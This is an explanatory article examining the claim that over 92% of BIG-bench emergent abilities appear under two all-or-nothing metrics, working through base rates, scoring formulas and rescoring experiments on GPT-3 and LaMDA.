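# The finding that over 92% of claimed BIG-bench emergent abilities appear under two metrics

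## What was claimed to be emergent, and how it was scored

Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, appear under only two scoring rules. An emergent ability is, roughly, one that small language models lack and large ones have. The researchers took this clustering as a sign that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the scoring rather than the models.

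A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers usually train the same design at several sizes, which together form a model family. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set by training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, thirteen of Google's LaMDA, from 2.1 million to 137 billion, and three of Google's PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion. A scaling curve plots each model's test score against its size or the amount of computation used to train it.

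Cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as scale grows by more than seven orders of magnitude, but scores on particular tasks can rise abruptly. One arithmetic test in the 2022 paper covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score on it stays close to zero at smaller sizes, then jumps at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's score makes a similar jump at 68 billion.

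### The 2022 definition and its two parts

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, they write, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random, which they compare to a phase transition in physics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that other researchers dispute that the abilities appear suddenly.

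Schaeffer and his co-authors identify two separate claims in this account. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could say beforehand at what scale this would happen. Earlier writers combined the two. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) observed that a model's general performance is predictable, but that performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly". Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, call a task emergent when performance on it "unpredictably surges" from random to above random.

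Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A score could also rise gradually and still surprise everyone, if nothing in the smaller models suggested that it would rise. Read strictly, the one-line definition requires neither property, only that small models lack the ability and large ones have it. The description of the curve adds sharpness, and unpredictability is an inference. That inference rules out only one way of forecasting, which is to extrapolate from past scores on the same task. A forecaster with some other indicator might still predict the ability.

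The safety worry is that a dangerous ability could appear suddenly in a larger model, with no warning in smaller ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

### BIG-bench and the hand-annotated list

For the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The number of tasks varies by version. Wei and colleagues use 210, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite at least 220. The tasks cover subjects including linguistics, mathematics, childhood development, social bias and software. Some are multiple choice, and others require the model to write an answer.

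BIG-bench is useful for studying emergence because the project ran many models of different sizes on the same questions and published the results. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected these records for *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* and kept 56,143 after filtering. The records cover six model families and prompts with zero to five worked examples.

BIG-bench does not come with a label saying which tasks are emergent in the 2022 sense. Wei and colleagues supplied the labels by hand, sorting all 210 tasks:

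| Label | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing with scale | 58 |
| Emergent, first seen with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent, first seen with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat: no model does better than random | 45 |
| Other | 40 |

Just under a third of the tasks, 67, count as emergent, more than the number that improve smoothly. The flat group includes sudoku and finding checkmate in one move, and Wei and colleagues treat its tasks as candidates for future emergence. On most of the remaining 40 tasks, models beat chance but size makes no clear difference. On five, larger models do worse, and a few others had too few questions or incomplete runs.

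Wei and colleagues checked the keywords that task authors had attached to their tasks and found no clear trend in which subjects had emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares of them, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from those subjects.

*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a blog post by the first author, Wei, lists the same 67 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this hand-annotated list. The post's other 70 items fall outside the 92% figure. They include 51 subjects from MMLU, a test built from exam-style questions, single tasks from other papers, and a dozen prompting and training techniques. For each BIG-bench task, the post gives the model at which the ability first appeared, but not the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score.

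| First appeared with | Tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 3 |
| PaLM, middle size | 14 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 25 |

GPT-3 175B, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B are each the largest model in their family, and together they account for 48 of the 67 tasks. For those tasks, only the last point on the curve shows the jump. The next-largest PaLM model has 62 billion parameters, so the scores can't distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump between those two sizes.

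The three tasks first seen with PaLM 8B are odder. PaLM 8B is the smallest PaLM model, so the family has no smaller member in which the ability was missing. The tasks were called emergent because earlier models, some of them many times larger, had scored near random. That is a difference between families and hardly an effect of size. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such differences occur. They list 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B beats chance while the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B do not, and they suggest better training data as one possible reason.

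Sorting the tasks also took a good deal of judgement. The criterion depends on the phrase "near-random", which Wei and colleagues do not define with a number. They concede that this makes the definition potentially subjective, but argue that any cut-off they picked would have been just as subjective. As a safeguard, two co-authors went through the tasks together and agreed on every one they called emergent.

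The paper's list of emergent tasks leaves some out. Its appendix classifies "periodic elements", a task about the chemical elements, as smoothly increasing, but a chart elsewhere in the paper presents it as one of three emergent tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduce its curve as a published example of emergence. The "arithmetic" task is among the leftovers, with a note that it emerges at 1 billion parameters and so fits none of the categories, although the closely related "modified arithmetic" is the paper's first example of emergence. The "logical args" task is labelled emergent but has only 32 questions. Guessing with a 50% chance of being right on each would give a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so it is hard to tell random from above-random performance on a test that short.

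The list is still useful. One or two wrong labels would barely change a count of 67, and Wei and colleagues published every label so that others could check them. But 67 is the number of curves that looked like jumps to two careful readers in 2022, so any percentage calculated from the list depends on their judgment.

### Five ways to score one answer

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that different metrics can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether an ability is emergent. A single arithmetic problem can show how much their results differ.

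In a simplified example, a model is asked to add 100 and 278, and each digit is one token. The correct answer is 378. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first digit, 3, and 0.8 to the second, 7. For the last digit, it assigns 0.3 to the correct 8 and 0.5 to 6. It writes the most likely digit each time, so it answers 376.

For the multiple-choice metrics, suppose the same model must choose between 378 and 376. Multiplying the digit probabilities gives 0.216 for 378 and 0.36 for 376. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.375 and 0.625.

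| Metric | Rule | Score here | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple Choice Grade | 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | 0 | higher |
| Exact String Match | 1 if the output is identical to the target text, otherwise 0 | 0 | higher |
| Token edit distance | number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target | 1 | lower |
| Brier score | with two options, the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one | 0.39 | lower |
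| Cross-entropy loss | negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, averaged over tokens | 0.51 | lower |

The Brier score is (1 − 0.375)², or 0.39. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln 0.9, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.3, which is 0.51, and almost four-fifths of it comes from the last digit. BIG-bench also uses many other metrics, and two that come up often in this debate are BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU gives a higher score when the output shares more short runs of words with a reference text. ROUGE is a family of overlap measures, one of which is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts have in common.

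Under the first two rules in the table, 376 scores the same as a wildly wrong answer. Token edit distance gives credit for the two correct digits. The Brier score and cross-entropy loss are continuous metrics, computed from the model's probabilities rather than its written answer, so they change whenever those probabilities do. A slightly better model might assign a probability of 0.35 to the 8 and 0.45 to the 6. It would still write 376, so the first three scores would not change, but its Brier score would improve to 0.32 and its cross-entropy loss to 0.46.

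Continuous metrics also miss information. Cross-entropy loss, for example, depends only on the probability the model gives the correct text, not on how the rest is distributed. If the first model, which gives the 8 a probability of 0.3, spread the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other nine digits, 8 would be its most likely digit. The model would then write 378 and get full marks on Exact String Match, but its cross-entropy loss would still be 0.51. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't by itself show when the model starts answering correctly.

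Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match are the two metrics behind the 92% figure. Schaeffer and colleagues call the first "discontinuous" and the second "nonlinear". Both score each item as either 0 or 1, but their expected scores change differently as the model's probabilities shift. Under Multiple Choice Grade, an item's score stays at 0 until the correct option becomes more probable than every other option, then jumps to 1. For Exact String Match, Schaeffer and colleagues consider the chance of getting every token right. For the sum above, a model that draws each digit at random according to its probabilities would write 378 with a chance of 0.216. That chance rises gradually as the probability of any one correct digit increases, but it does not rise in a straight line when the probabilities of all the correct digits increase together.

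The distinction is real, but it depends on how the model produces its text. If the model always writes its most likely token, as in the example, the Exact String Match score on each item flips as abruptly as the Multiple Choice Grade score does. "Two discontinuous metrics" is therefore a loose summary of the finding. "Two all-or-nothing metrics" is safer because it describes how both metrics score a single answer.

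## How the 92% figure was obtained and what it can show

Schaeffer and colleagues could experiment on GPT-3 because OpenAI let the public query it. Most other model families with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outsiders at the time, so for those the researchers had to do a meta-analysis of published results, using BIG-bench. The 92% figure comes from that meta-analysis.

The analysis counts triplets, each a combination of task, metric and model family, such as word unscrambling, Exact String Match and LaMDA. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the scoring causes the jumps, emergent triplets should cluster under certain metrics, and those metrics should be nonlinear or discontinuous. They looked for this pattern first with a formula and then with Wei's hand-annotated list.

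### The automatic emergence score

The formula comes from the BIG-bench project's own 2022 paper. Put a family's scores in order of model size and call them y₁, y₂ and so on. Then:

Emergence score = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

The numerator is the range of the scores, and the denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. The sign s is +1 if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst score, and −1 if it is smaller. A curve therefore gets a high emergence score when its total rise is much bigger than its typical step.

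Two invented curves show the difference:

| Scores, smallest model to largest | Range | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 41 |
| 0.03, 0.13, 0.23, 0.33, 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |

Both curves end at 0.43. In the first, the squared steps are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.16. Their median is 0.0001, so the one large step does not affect the denominator, which is the square root of that median. The score is 0.41 / 0.01 = 41. In the second curve, every step is 0.10.

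The formula is a crude detector that does not account for chance performance or how well the best model performs. Dividing every number in the first curve by 100 leaves the emergence score at 41, although the largest model would then get less than half a percent of the answers right. If more than half the steps are exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. This can easily happen with Exact String Match, because several small models in a row may get nothing right.

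The emergence score also works badly for families with few models. A perfectly steady rise scores one less than the number of models, which is 12 for LaMDA's thirteen sizes and 2 for PaLM's three. But if PaLM's two smaller models perform equally and the largest performs much better, the emergence score is only about 1.4, because the median of two numbers is their average and so includes the large step. For PaLM, the clearest possible jump therefore gets a lower score than a straight line. Of the 67 hand-labelled tasks, 42 first emerged in PaLM.

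With this formula, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, though they do not state how high a score had to be to count. The five include Multiple Choice Grade, Exact String Match and ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE based on longest shared sequences. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a high score "only suggests emergence", so they turned to the hand-annotated list.

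### From the hand-annotated list to 92%

The listed emergent abilities appear under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appear under either Multiple Choice Grade or Exact String Match.

Wei's list doesn't include metrics, so the metric in each triplet must have come from elsewhere, probably from BIG-bench itself. Ye and colleagues note that BIG-bench defines one preferred metric for each task, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the four metrics as preferred ones. If each of the 67 tasks counts once, the figure is almost certainly 62 out of 67, or 92.5%, since 61 would be 91% and 63 would be 94%. The other two metrics would then account for the remaining five tasks.

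On this reading, the 92% describes how BIG-bench officially scores the tasks that Wei and his co-authors had labelled emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained it without rescoring any answers. In a separate test, they rescored some of LaMDA's answers, which gives more direct evidence about what causes the jumps.

### From clustering to cause

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an emergent ability is real, a given task and model family should show it under all reasonable metrics.
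2. The claimed emergent abilities appear almost entirely under two metrics.
3. Therefore the choice of metric, and not a sudden change in the models, is responsible for the apparent jumps.

The first premise depends heavily on the word "reasonable". In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that for many tasks people care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have a threshold.

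Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. Suppose a model learns that the sum of two three-digit numbers has three or four digits. Its token edit distance will improve because its answers are about the right length, but it still can't add. If it later suddenly learned to add, its earlier progress on length would make the curve look more gradual.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to accept. If a model really went from failing a task to doing it reliably in one step, most measures of correctness should show at least some of the change. It would be suspicious if an ability appeared under one metric and no other metric showed any change.

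The bigger problem is the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Interpreting the 92% requires a base rate, the share of all BIG-bench tasks, emergent or not, that use the two metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't give one. Similarly, learning that 92% of a city's parking fines went to petrol cars would mean little unless we knew what share of its cars run on petrol.

### How common the two metrics are

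A rough base rate is available from a paper on an unrelated subject. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wanted a manageable set of BIG-bench tasks on which to test automatically written prompts. They started with 212 and removed tasks in stages:

| Filter | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All BIG-bench tasks | 212 |
| Keep only tasks in BIG-bench's standard data format, JSON | 170 |
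| Drop tasks with more than one subtask | 127 |
| Drop tasks with fewer than 150 examples | 74 |
| Drop tasks without human baselines | 67 |
| Drop tasks that use neither multiple choice nor exact match | 57 |

The last step kept 57 of 67 tasks, or about 85%. (It is a coincidence that this 67 equals the number of emergent tasks. They are different sets.)

If 85% of all BIG-bench tasks use the two metrics, we would expect about 57 of the 67 emergent tasks to use them even if metrics had nothing to do with emergence. The actual number is about 62, which leaves only about five tasks for the metric explanation to account for.

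The same numbers show that emergence is about twice as common, task for task, under the two metrics as under the others. The two metrics account for 85% of the 210 tasks, or 178.5, and 92% of the 67 emergent tasks, or 61.6, so about 35% of their tasks are emergent. The other metrics account for the remaining 31.5 tasks, of which 5.4, or 17%, are emergent. The 92-to-8 split is a ratio of more than eleven to one because the two metrics also cover most of the tasks.

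This calculation is an illustration, because the 85% comes from a filtered subset and the rate for the whole suite is probably different. The suite has 39 preferred metrics, and each presumably belongs to at least one task. At least 37 tasks must then use something other than the two metrics, which caps the base rate at about 82%, unless single tasks have subtasks with different preferred metrics. The base rate could also be much lower. The first filter removed 42 tasks, most of which run as programs and can have their own scoring rules. Some BIG-bench metrics, such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached", look made for particular tasks. If all 42 removed tasks used such metrics, and 85% of the other 170 used one of the two, the base rate would be 68%.

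| Assumed share of tasks under the two metrics | Emergent among them | Emergent among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 32% | 32% |
| 85% | 35% | 17% |
| 82% | 36% | 14% |
| 68% | 43% | 8% |

The first row is the break-even case, in which the 92% would be no evidence for the metric explanation. At 68%, emergence would be about five times as common under the two metrics as under the others, a substantial difference.

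Matching the two sets of published labels task by task gives a more direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues name 55 of the 57 tasks that passed their final filter and all ten that failed it. Wei and colleagues list 27 of the 55 as emergent, but only one of the ten. That one is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, whose jump Wei and colleagues plotted in BLEU. If emergence were unrelated to the filter, ten tasks drawn at random from the 65 would include at most one emergent task about 2% of the time. Ten is a small group, but the difference is in the direction that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted.

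The clustering doesn't show that the metrics cause the jumps. Nobody assigned metrics to tasks at random, so differences between the tasks could produce the same clustering. Multiple choice suits questions with a definite right answer. The ten tasks that failed the filter include open-ended ones such as "topical chat" and "few shot nlg" (natural language generation), for which an exact match would make little sense. The 42 tasks removed at the start include guessing games and tests of social bias, and only two of them are on the emergent list. A test of social bias may not measure an ability that a model could acquire, whatever the metric.

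The prediction that emergence should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics has a further problem. Schaeffer and colleagues put Multiple Choice Grade, Exact String Match and ROUGE-L-Sum in that category. When Ye and colleagues filtered the BIG-bench records, they kept only experiments whose preferred metric was one of these three, which retained 93% of the records remaining at that step. This percentage counts experiment records rather than tasks, and it covers three metrics, so it can't replace the 85%. But it suggests that almost any result from BIG-bench, emergent or not, would appear mainly under metrics of the predicted kind, so the prediction was unlikely to fail.

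The finding that only 4 of 39 metrics show emergence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 37 of the metrics share only a few dozen tasks, many have just one task each. About a third of all BIG-bench tasks are emergent, so a metric with one task would show no emergence about two-thirds of the time by chance. Even so, if each of the 37 had one task, about 12 should show emergence, but only two do on the hand-annotated list. This again fits the metric explanation, but it could also reflect the kinds of tasks that have unusual metrics.

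### Smooth curves under the same metrics

If the two metrics were enough to create a jump, every task that uses them and improves with scale should have one. Many don't. Three examples are on Wei and colleagues' list of smoothly increasing tasks and also passed the metric filter of Zhou and colleagues:

- Implicatures: decide whether a speaker's indirect reply means yes or no.
- Object counting: count the objects of various types in a question.
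- Operators: apply a mathematical operation that the question defines in words.

The first is multiple choice and the other two require a written answer, so both forms of all-or-nothing scoring can give a smooth curve. Six more of the 55 named tasks are on the smooth list, including "intent recognition" and "reasoning about colored objects". Another 13 are flat, with no model scoring better than chance.

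Of the 36 tasks in this group that improve with scale, performance jumps on 27 and rises smoothly on 9. An all-or-nothing metric may make a jump more likely, but which tasks show one must depend on something about the task or the models. The metric explanation is compatible with this split if it includes other conditions, such as how many tokens the model has to get right. The split does rule out the simplest reading of the 92%, that the scoring rule alone turns steady progress into a jump.

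### What the other metrics on a task can add

Schaeffer and colleagues can answer part of the base-rate objection because BIG-bench often scores the same task with several metrics. If a task's answers show no emergence under the other metrics, it matters less that few tasks have those as their preferred metrics. The comparison would use two scores for the same answers, so differences between kinds of tasks would not affect it.

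This would be a strong argument if the analysis had made that comparison task by task, but the published count doesn't show that it did. The count covers only each task's one "preferred" metric, and the hand-annotated list adds no others. To make the case, one would need to check each of the 67 emergent tasks under every other metric on record for it and report how often the jump disappears. It would not always disappear, since a few tasks jump under every metric that BIG-bench provides for them.

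### Jumps by chance

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some emergent abilities may be flukes. Anyone who looks at enough noisy curves will find a few that seem to jump, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. They write that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, for a total of around a million combinations. With so many, it might be surprising if none looked emergent by chance.

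The multiplication is wrong, because 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, less than a tenth of a million. Even 88,000 is probably far too high, since 40 is roughly the number of preferred metrics in the whole suite, not the number for each task. One metric per task would give 2,200 triplets, and three would give 6,600.

The more triplets there are, the more cases of apparent emergence chance can explain. If one curve in 10,000 looked emergent by accident, a million triplets would produce about 100 false cases, more than the 67 BIG-bench tasks that Wei and his co-authors labelled emergent. With 88,000 triplets there would be about nine, and with 2,200 most likely none. The BIG-bench part of Wei's list includes only three model families. Three families across 210 tasks give about 630 curves, so chance could explain all 67 labels only if more than one curve in ten looked emergent by accident.

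Chance could explain why some tasks were labelled emergent, but probably not most of them. At least 22 of the 67 emergent tasks are among those that Zhou and colleagues dropped for having fewer than 150 examples. Even with 150 two-option questions, guessing has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a modest rise on one of these tasks could be noise, especially when it rests on a single large model. But Wei and colleagues required performance substantially above random, and 27 of their emergent tasks passed all of Zhou's filters, including the one for size.

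## How a metric can turn steady improvement into a jump

Even if jumps appeared under all-or-nothing metrics and no others, that would not establish what causes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism, using a short mathematical model in which a language model improves steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Before Schaeffer and his co-authors, the BIG-bench paper had reported that accuracy on a task can jump while the log-probability of the correct answers improves smoothly. Both Wei and Schaeffer credit it with this observation. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on six emergent tasks and warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and his co-authors turned the idea into testable predictions.

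### From loss to exact match

Call the number of parameters N and the number of tokens in the correct answer L. The model has four steps:

1. Loss falls as a power law in size: loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.
2. The chance of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss), because cross-entropy loss is −ln p.
3. Exact String Match requires all L tokens to be right, so its expected score is about p^L.
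4. Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens, so its expected value is about L(1 − p).

For a five-token answer, the numbers look like this. The sizes assume α = −1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Chance per token, p | Relative model size | Exact match, p^5 | Edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

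As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls by one each time. Exact match rises by 0.14 in the first step and by 0.42 in the second.

Scaling curves usually have a logarithmic size axis, and on such a plot longer answers don't make the rise steeper. Exact match on L tokens equals exp(−L(N/c)^α), and multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. With α = −1, a model needs five times as many parameters to do as well on five tokens as on one, so the curve shifts right without changing shape. Miranda, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that the mathematical model gives sharp rises even for one-token answers. The main effect of a longer answer is that the curve stays flat across more of the models developers have built.

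The formula can reproduce one of the best-known jumps. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that GPT-3 gets 1% of three-digit additions right with about 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The formula predicts that −ln(accuracy), which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for these models, falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The smallest model has, more exactly, 6.7 billion parameters, so the first two values imply an exponent of about −0.9. Extending that power law to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of 79%, close to the reported 80%.

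This example covers only one task, and because the percentages are rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Still, the jump from 8% to 80% doesn't require a break in the underlying trend. It also looks more sudden because GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues list such gaps among large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, along with the choice of metric and small test sets.

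### Assumptions the authors call false

The formula p^L is exact only if every token is equally likely to be right and the errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues write in a footnote that independence "is not true" and in an appendix that a constant error rate is "empirically false". They keep the independence assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. They keep the constant error rate because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the paper's scope.

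The jump can disappear if token errors are not independent. Suppose a model gets half of all tokens right. With independent errors, it gets 3% of five-token answers fully right. If it instead gets every token right on half the questions and every token wrong on the rest, exact match is 50%, though the average edit distance is 2.5 in both cases. With errors grouped this way, exact match would rise in a straight line with p. Differences in accuracy between tokens have the opposite effect, making exact match lower than the average accuracy would predict. In the earlier example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the digits of 378. Cubing their average gives 0.30, but the actual chance of writing 378 was 0.216.

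A more basic assumption is that p rises smoothly. Scaling laws describe average loss over ordinary text, and loss on the digits of a sum could behave differently. If a model suddenly learned to carry, both p and exact match would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say they chose the power law only for illustration, but their explanation still needs the error rate per token to change smoothly.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives almost the same formula. Suppose a task takes several steps, and the success rate on each step follows the formula with its own exponent. Hu and colleagues prove that the exponent for the whole task can then weaken as models grow but can't strengthen, because progress comes to depend on the step that improves slowest. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks with unusual patterns in the prompt, they found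 that it did strengthen, which compounding steps can't explain. Their models had at most 2.4 billion parameters and they used only 20 questions per task, so it is unclear how common this is.

### Small test sets

A test with few questions can make low accuracy look like zero. If a model has probability p = 0.3 of getting each token right, its exact-match accuracy on five tokens is 0.0024. On 100 questions, it would average 0.24 correct answers and score zero about 78% of the time. It would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Token edit distance would show the model's progress much sooner. If each token is a digit, the model averages 3.5 wrong tokens per answer, compared with 4.5 for random guessing.

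Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each question up to 100,000 times, until the model produced a correct answer. Small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. Hu and colleagues prefer repeated sampling to switching metrics because exact match is the metric evaluators care about.

The method works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. In a task that involves naming films from emoji, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by luck. On a four-option question, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the noise from lucky guesses can hide small improvements.

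Finer measurement does more to make a jump predictable than to make it less sharp. Exact-match scores still climb from almost nothing to a high level, and a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries doesn't have the ability in any practical sense. But detecting tiny success rates, instead of recording them as zero, lets forecasters extrapolate from them.

### Multiple choice needs a separate explanation

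Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, because they also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that Multiple Choice Grade is discontinuous. It clearly is for a single question, where the grade flips from 0 to 1.

A task's score, however, is an average over many questions, and averaging can smooth out the steps. Suppose the smallest model in a family gets all 100 questions in a task wrong, and the sizes at which the family starts getting each one right are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 to 100 billion parameters. Each doubling in size then adds about 15 correct answers, so the score rises steadily. If all these sizes instead lie between 40 and 60 billion, the score jumps from 0 to 100 within that range under the same metric.

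Multiple Choice Grade therefore produces a jump only if many questions cross the threshold at similar model sizes. Schaeffer's mathematical model assumes a single value of p for each model size, so all the questions cross at once.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the threshold to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply because, at any given time, the athlete's jumps are all about the same height. Children in a class would first clear the hurdle at different ages, so the share who could do it would rise slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalises the idea by defining the score as the probability that a hidden, continuous quantity exceeds a cut-off.

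Wu and Lo (2024) offer a possible reason why many questions cross together. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they ran 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an exam-style test, and grouped the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easiest questions began its second rise.

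One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the same option with hot and cold reversed, apparently because they overlooked "doesn't". The flat part of the curve therefore hid real changes, which fits the metric explanation. But the turning point also seems to reflect a change in the models, since the sharp rise on MMLU remained under a version of the Brier score.

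The threshold can also move. On a four-option question, a probability of 0.4 for the correct option is enough if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that such shifts among wrong options don't average out over many questions. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options' probabilities, so using it doesn't restore predictability.

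### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. Under exact match, scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same answers with token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. After generating more test questions, they found that every model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

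Because the answers stayed the same, the difference between the two curves must come from the metric. This makes the experiment better evidence about causes than the 92% figure, which comes from comparing different tasks.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because they see irregularities in several of the edit-distance curves and no statistical test backs the claimed match with the mathematical model. They also object that the plot with extra test data has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Accuracy does still jump, but Schaeffer and colleagues expected a steep rise and needed the logarithmic axis to show that the small models' scores weren't zero. The small number of models seems a more serious weakness. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so even the edit-distance curve can't rule out a sudden change between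 them.

The two sides also disagree about which metric is fair. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer calls metrics such as exact match "very harsh judges". Berti and colleagues point out that token edit distance can be too lenient. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000, but it gets the same score as 9725 because each is one token away from the correct answer.

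The second experiment used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's Multiple Choice Grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and note that one task in the comparison, on Swahili-English proverbs, showed no jump even under Multiple Choice Grade. This is a small sample to generalise from, since the hand-annotated list has 67 tasks.

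A model's Brier score can improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of two-option questions but is always 90% confident in its answer, and is right half the time. Its average Brier score is 0.41. If it gave each option 50% instead, its score would improve to 0.25, though it would know no more. Something like this may happen in practice, because Wei and colleagues found that larger LaMDA models give less extreme probabilities.

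### Creating jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create abrupt jumps in the abilities of image models, where they knew of none. They trained small models of increasing size and made the metric stricter.

| Network | Task | Measure that improves smoothly | Strict metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Compress and rebuild small photographs | Average squared error | Share of images with an error below a cut-off |
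| Transformer | Classify handwritten characters | Accuracy on single images | 1 if every image in a short sequence is right, otherwise 0 |
| Convolutional network | Recognise handwritten digits | Accuracy on single images | 1 if every image in a group is right, otherwise 0 |

All three strict metrics produced curves that resembled published examples of emergence. Miranda called this an "interventional experiment", because the researchers changed one variable and observed the effect. The results show that a strict metric can create a jump where a softer one shows steady progress, but not that strict metrics created the jumps on BIG-bench. The researchers were looking for a jump and could choose a cut-off or group size that gave one. In the autoencoder experiment, they report a sharp rise only for "particular choices" of the cut-off.

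### What the paper does not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their main claim between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they concluded from their mathematical model that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the conference version, they changed this sentence to say that the choice of metric can explain the observation of emergent abilities, but they left the stronger claim in the heading above it.

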